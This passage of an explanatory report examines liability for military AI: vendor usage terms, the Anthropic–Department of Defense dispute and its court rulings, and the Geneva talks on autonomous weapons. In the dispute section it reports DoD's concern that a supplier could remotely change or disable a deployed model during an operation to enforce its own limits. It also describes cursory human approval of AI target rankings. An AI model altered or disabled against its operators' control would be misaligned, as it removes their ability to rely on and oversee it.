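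Vendors' terms differ in the uses they permit and the responsibility the vendor accepts. Meta licenses its Llama models "as is", with no warranty. Its usage policy forbids military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US agencies and their contractors. Palantir said after Minab that it takes no responsibility for the data in Maven. OpenAI's agreement with DoD, parts of which the company published in early 2026, permits use for all lawful purposes but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or DoD policy requires human control. OpenAI said the agreement refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy would not loosen this limit. The limit does not cover models that rank targets for a person to approve.

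### The dispute between Anthropic and DoD

DoD began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). A $200 million contract followed in July 2025. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". These prohibitions conflicted with Hegseth's January 2026 order to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

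Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals ruling, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in DoD systems presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later DoD ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

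Anthropic and DoD meant different things by reliability. Amodei argued that today's most advanced models make too many errors to control fully autonomous weapons and would endanger troops and civilians. DoD was concerned about relying on a supplier that might change or disable the model during an operation to enforce its own limits. Anthropic replied that it could not do this once the model was running on DoD's systems.

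Anthropic's claim about errors is plausible, since nobody has published evidence that any frontier model can select targets safely without human review, but no public test settles it. A blanket prohibition is also a crude substitute for measuring how often models fail. DoD's concern is legitimate too, and applies to any software that a supplier can change remotely. DoD could address much of this risk by holding its own copy of the model and checking that nobody has altered it. At a hearing in May, two judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough for the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Distrust can distinguish one supplier from another, but unpredictability is less useful for that because the models that replaced Claude are unpredictable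 too.

The two sides also disagreed about who sets the limits. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and DoD, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports. Unlike companies, elected governments answer to voters for how they fight, and a commander cannot ask a supplier's permission in the middle of a battle. Anthropic answered that a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and that DoD may then buy from someone else. These positions conflict only when the government punishes the company for refusing, which was the main issue in court.

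Anthropic filed two suits on March 9 because DoD had relied on two separate legal powers. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on August 27 that the government had acted illegally. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*) and had no basis to believe that the company would sabotage its model. Lin noted that days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Her order still leaves DoD free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

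The federal appeals court in Washington, which was reviewing the other power, reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing one company's financial losses against the military's need for AI during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation, two to one. The majority considered balancing the risks of new technology to be Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

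On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). No decision on the petition was publicly known by early December 2026, so the designation, which the appeals court had upheld, remained in force.

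Neither court had to decide who would pay if Claude helped to select a clinic as a target, but the dispute affects that question. By insisting that it alone decides how to use a model, DoD makes it easier for a supplier to argue that a harmful use was the military's own decision. The supplier would still be responsible for what it trained the model to do. A company that drops its usage limits also gives up an argument that DoD misused the product, although a written warning that a model is unsafe for some task might still protect it.

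### What Geneva decided about autonomous weapons

New international rules could make a state's liability clearer by defining what it must do when it uses autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to start developing such rules. A group of government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, building on a report that the group adopted by consensus on September 4, according to a UN transcript.

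The parties did not decide whether the result will be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding treaty, and that campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. Because the convention works by consensus, either country could block a binding mandate. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

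Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports that the mandate is for states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, so the same states can block the text again in 2028. If the instrument were a binding protocol, a state that had accepted it and broke one of its rules, such as a duty to test a weapon in the conditions where it will operate, would owe reparation for the resulting harm. Breaking a voluntary rule would create no such obligation, though courts might use the rule as evidence of what a careful army does.

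Decision-support systems will probably fall outside the new rules. The UN guidance that JURIST cites limits the term "autonomous weapons" to systems that act without human intervention, which excludes Maven and the nomination system. Unless the experts define human control more strictly, a state could exempt a system by having an analyst approve the system's choices, even if the analyst had only 17 seconds for each one.
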